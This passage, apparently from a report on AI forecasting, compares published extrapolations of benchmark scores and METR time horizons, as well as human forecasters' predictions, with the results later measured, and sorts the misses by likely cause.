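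For the simple scaffold, the closest match is Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), a leaderboard on which most models have only a command line. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro both scored 76.4 percent and GPT-5.2 scored 75.8 percent, so the forecast of 54 percent was about 22 points too low. The match isn't exact, because GPT-5.2 used an average of 2.09 million tokens per task, more than Pimpale and colleagues allowed, and their limit of 50 messages might have stopped some runs that would have succeeded. But Claude Opus 4.5 used an average of only 1.04 million tokens, and Pimpale and colleagues' scaffold had more tools than the leaderboard's, so the limits probably explain only part of the error.

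Pimpale and colleagues had forecast that in January 2026 the best scaffold would beat the simple one by 33 points, but the actual difference was 4.5 points. By then, leading models reasoned at length without help from a scaffold, so running a model in a simple scaffold no longer meant using little computation. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts left out this kind of progress and might be too conservative. The forecasts were too conservative for the simple scaffold and for Cybench, but not for the best scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified.

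The RE-Bench comparison is the least reliable. The benchmark has seven open-ended machine learning problems, scored so that the starting code gets 0 and an expert's solution gets 1. Gemini 3 Pro's score of 1.13 covers only five of the problems and was measured under rules that allowed many attempts. Under those rules, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.61 at the end of 2024, using the best of 128 attempts at each problem, but its score in the data behind the 0.73 forecast was 0.51. The forecast was probably too low, but by less than the gap in the table.

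Pimpale and colleagues also forecast that agents with the best scaffolds would reach 90 percent on SWE-bench Verified around March 2026, with a 95 percent interval from October 2025 to September 2027. They expected agents with a simple scaffold to reach it in January 2028. By 1 September 2026, Vals AI already listed ten models above 90 percent in its simple scaffold, led by Claude Opus 5 at 97.0 percent, so that forecast was at least 16 months too late. For a score of 1 on RE-Bench, they gave an interval from August 2025 to May 2033, which is so wide that the early result is only weak evidence for the forecast.

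### How flawed tasks affect the verdict

Faults in SWE-bench Verified could explain the whole six-point error in the forecast for the best scaffolds. The OpenAI audit described earlier found serious faults in 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or 16.4 percent. If no correct repair could pass any of those tasks, the highest legitimate score would be 83.6 percent, and 80.9 percent would be close to that maximum.

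That is probably too pessimistic. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page rates the benchmark as flawed but mentions an earlier estimate that 5 to 10 percent of the tasks had errors. In its review of the 2025 forecasts, Epoch AI doubted that flaws had held scores down to about 80 percent, partly because the many models it had tested had together solved 87 percent of the problems. But even a few unsolvable tasks affect the comparison, because Pimpale and colleagues assumed in their curve that a perfect agent would score 100 percent. Scaling their forecast of 87 percent to a maximum of 90 to 95 percent gives roughly 78 to 83 percent, which includes the actual score.

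Claude Opus 5 later scored 97 percent, which shows that agents can pass most of the faulty tasks. They may be better at guessing what a badly written test requires, or they may have seen the published repairs during training, in which case the score would overstate their ability. Because faulty tests lower scores and familiar tasks raise them, a six-point error on this benchmark is weak evidence about whether the forecast of ability was right.

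Scores also depend on who runs the test. Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, test environments and token limits in February 2026, and reports that models did significantly better as a result. It also leaves out 16 tasks that don't run reliably on its computers.

### The time-horizon trend

Kwa and colleagues estimated that the 50% time horizon of frontier models had doubled every 207 days since 2019, with a 95 percent interval of 166 to 240 days. One way to test this trend is to start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and has a horizon of 60 minutes. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 346 days later, so the forecast is

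60 minutes × 2^(346/207) = 191 minutes, or about 3.2 hours

METR measured 11 hours and 59 minutes, nearly four times the forecast. The trend would have reached 12 hours in March 2027, 13 months late. The table repeats the calculation with other doubling times from the 2025 paper.

| Basis of the doubling time | Days | Forecast for Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Slow end of the interval | 240 | 2.7 hours |
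| All models since 2019 | 207 | 3.2 hours |
| Fast end of the interval | 166 | 4.2 hours |
| Models from 2024 only | 143 | 5.4 hours |
| Results on SWE-bench Verified | 70 | 31 hours |

The measured horizon implies a doubling time of about 97 days, well outside the interval for the main trend. That interval covers uncertainty about the tasks and runs in the data, but not the possibility that progress would speed up.

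METR had raised this possibility in March 2025, when it said that recent trends might predict future performance better than those from before 2024. Fitting the trend only to models from 2024 and 2025 moved the predicted date for month-long tasks forward by about two and a half years. METR was fairly confident only that the horizon would double between one and four times a year. This wider range gives a horizon of 1.9 to 13.8 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and the actual result was near the top of it.

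The test is fragile because it starts from a single model. If the 207-day trend starts from o3, which had a horizon of 110 minutes in April 2025, it gives a horizon of 4.9 hours. Kwa and colleagues had already noticed that o3 was above the long-run trend.

The change of task suite also complicates the comparison, because the horizons of 60 minutes and 12 hours come from the new suite and the 207-day doubling time comes from the old one. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the trend is somewhat sensitive to the mix of tasks. The revision raised GPT-5's horizon by 55 percent and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11 percent, but lowered those of two GPT-4 versions by 35 and 57 percent. Lowering older models' horizons and raising newer models' horizons makes the trend steeper, although no model's ability has changed. The 31 tasks of eight hours or more largely determine whether a model's horizon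 is estimated at six hours or twelve, but only five of them have a measured human time.

In March 2026, METR corrected an error in its curve fitting. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent and had less effect on earlier ones. An error of that size, about a third of a doubling, could not explain a fourfold miss.

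The horizons are imprecise. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), by a main author of the original work, warns that many people overstate their precision. *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49* gives METR's first estimate for that model, with a 95 percent interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. If the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 had the same proportions, its lower end would be about 4.5 hours, still above the forecast.

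In January 2026, METR estimated that the doubling time since 2024 was 89 days. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 60-minute time horizon, this predicts 14.8 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, much closer to the measured value than the 3.2 hours predicted by a 207-day doubling time. But the 89-day estimate came from a fit that included most of this growth, so the match is accommodation, not a successful forecast. A fairer test starts from the 320-minute horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, which was in the fit. Claude Opus 4.6 was released 73 days later, when the 89-day doubling time predicts a horizon of 9.4 hours and the 207-day one predicts 6.8 hours. The 89-day prediction was closer, but this test covers only one model and about ten weeks.

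The trend fitted to all the data since 2019 barely showed the change of pace. Its doubling time in the same January 2026 update was still about 196 days, because several years of slower growth dominated the average.

At least one model published in 2025 did predict faster growth. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the 80% horizon with a timelines model that the group published in April 2025 alongside *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI research becomes automated within a few years. The horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve the group originally published, which contained an error. The central trajectory was also one of those in which AI systems match the best human coders by March 2027, so it does not represent all of the model's forecasts. The result is encouraging, but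 it would be stronger evidence if the group had published the correct curve first.

Later estimates also show fast growth. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the doubling time in 2025 at roughly 3.5 months. *METR Time Horizons* estimates growth of about ten times a year, compared with about three times before 2024. It forecasts slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) takes up a sizable share of compute spending, because developers then can't increase that share as quickly.

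That prediction will be hard to check with the current tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* labels measurements above 16 hours as unreliable, and 16 hours is less than half a doubling above Claude Opus 4.6's horizon. The same limit affects Kwa and colleagues' forecast that the horizon would pass one month of work (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031. A doubling time of 97 days would bring that date forward to early 2027, but METR would need much longer tasks to confirm the result.

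A separate forecast of progress in models that answer without written reasoning was also too slow. Researchers using data up to April 2026 gave a median forecast that the 50% horizon for such answers could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that the model's horizon was probably already 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all the tasks, but even the low end of the full range, 8 minutes to an hour, is above the level forecast for 2028.

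### How human forecasters did

Human forecasters have often underestimated progress too. In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt's research group at Berkeley started a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays professional forecasters for accuracy. The forecasters gave probability distributions for the best scores on four benchmarks at the end of June in each of the next four years. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) compared the first forecasts with the results. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the forecast was 12.7 percent and the result 50.3 percent. On MMLU, the exam questions mentioned earlier, the forecast was 57.1 percent and the result about 68 percent. Both results were in the far tails of the forecasters' distributions. However, progress on recognising deliberately altered pictures was somewhat slower than forecast.

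The MATH error depended on a single day. Google's Minerva model raised the best score from about 7 to 50 percent, and its results came out on the day the question closed. If the question had closed one day earlier, the forecast would have been about six points too high instead of 38 too low. The timing doesn't excuse the forecasters, who had given such a jump almost no chance, but the score for one dated question can depend heavily on when a paper appears.

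Hypermind's software also limited how wide some distributions could be. Steinhardt doubted that this limit explained the error, partly because he had paid another group, Samotsvety, for a forecast without it. The score reached in June 2022 was around the 75th percentile of Samotsvety's forecast for 2026.

Some forecasters did better the next year. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) scored forecasts he had registered in July 2022. The results were at the 41st percentile of his distribution for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. He had listed possible sources of improvement, such as larger models and better prompting, and estimated how much each would add. Most of them occurred, though he had forgotten that newer models would also train on more data. The crowd on Metaculus, a forecasting website, did about as well. Hypermind's forecasters again put far too little probability on the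 MMLU result, even though Steinhardt had publicly called their median too low.

Steinhardt also looked at a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament that asked participants to predict scores for 2024 instead of 2023. Those results did not exist yet, so he provisionally ranked the forecasters against newer Metaculus forecasts. The AI experts did better on this measure than the superforecasters, who are generalists with strong records on other topics.

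*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a larger survey, in which 421 people made forecasts for 2025 between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Most respondents had worked on or studied AI, and half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. According to Epoch AI, the survey's median forecast was close for FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems (40 percent, against a result of 40.7 percent), and too low for OSWorld (60 percent, against 72.6 percent).

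The FrontierMath forecast is less impressive than it looks because OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, raising the best reported score from 2 to 24 percent. The median pre-announcement forecast for the end of 2025 was already out of date by the end of 2024.

Even Ajeya Cotra, who came third in that survey, soon underestimated AI progress. She made a new set of predictions on 14 January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* reports that her software forecasts felt much too conservative the following month, and Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) says that by early March her forecast for the 50% horizon was clearly too low. The later post also reconsiders her prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal, which she had thought was refuted but then found more ambiguous.

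### People against extrapolation

There seems to be no study comparing human forecasters with a measure-based method on identical questions. The 2025 survey comes close to this comparison, though unintentionally, because it shares three benchmarks with Pimpale and colleagues and its questions were about 31 December 2025. The survey closed before they published, so respondents could not have copied their forecasts.

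| Benchmark | Extrapolation from release date | Median human forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The extrapolation was slightly closer on the first two benchmarks, but the differences were too small to matter. The human forecast was much closer on RE-Bench, but the respondents knew that many attempts would count, while Pimpale and colleagues were forecasting a more restrictive measure. Three benchmarks with different rules can't show which approach is better.

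The two approaches also overlap, since many respondents extrapolated from earlier scores. Epoch AI suspects that the Cybench forecasts were too low partly because some did not extrapolate. Others expected developers to avoid reporting high scores on a security benchmark. The survey also gave respondents an outdated starting point of 35 percent, because Binksmith and colleagues did not know that a US government institute had already measured 45 percent with o1.

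### Sorting the errors

A forecast can be wrong because of the task scale (including the curve that converts ability into a score), the trend in ability, elicitation or a flawed benchmark. It is hard to tell which of these caused the error from the final score alone, but comparing forecasts that share a step can rule some of them out.

Pimpale and colleagues used the same Elo trend for both of their SWE-bench Verified forecasts. The forecast for the best scaffold was six points too high, and the one for the simple scaffold was 22 points too low. A faster trend would have improved the simple-scaffold forecast but made the best-scaffold forecast worse, so the trend can't be the only problem. The best-scaffold forecasts for SWE-bench Verified and Cybench also missed in opposite directions, so the same argument applies to them.

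| Forecast | Error | Most likely main source |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, best scaffold | 6 points too high | Flawed benchmark |
| SWE-bench Verified, simple scaffold | 22 points too low | Elicitation |
| Cybench, best scaffold | 16 points too low | Task scale |
| RE-Bench | Up to 0.40 too low | Elicitation |
| 50% horizon, 207-day doubling | Nearly four times too low | Trend in ability |
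| MATH in June 2022 | 38 points too low | Trend in ability |

These labels are judgements, and most of the misses probably had more than one source. The Cybench miss plausibly came from a bad task scale. No model had solved more than 20 percent of the benchmark in the simple scaffold, so the curve had to extend far beyond most of the data, and the earlier example showed that two curves can agree at low scores and then diverge. But much less work had gone into the scaffolds behind the Cybench leaderboard results than into those for SWE-bench Verified, so elicitation may also have contributed.

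Elicitation can distort a forecast's starting point as well as its result. AI Futures Project reports that *AI 2027* predicted a rise on SWE-bench Verified from 72 percent to 85 percent by mid-2025, and that the best score by then was 74.5 percent. By these figures, only about a fifth of the expected gain occurred. But the 72 percent apparently came from OpenAI's announcement of o3, and Binksmith and colleagues did not accept that score in their survey because it counted the best of five attempts. The best single-attempt score in December 2024 was 62 percent. Measured from there, the top score rose by 12.5 points in about half a year, almost as much as the 13 points that *AI 2027* predicted.

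An error in the task scale has a limited effect on forecast dates. METR calculates that if its horizons were wrong by a factor of ten, the arrival of a given capability would shift by only about two years with a doubling time of 207 days. With a doubling time of 97 days, it would shift by less than 11 months. An error in the trend grows the further ahead the forecast extends. If the horizon doubles every 97 days, a forecast that assumes 207 days will be about four times too low after one year and 16 times too low after two.
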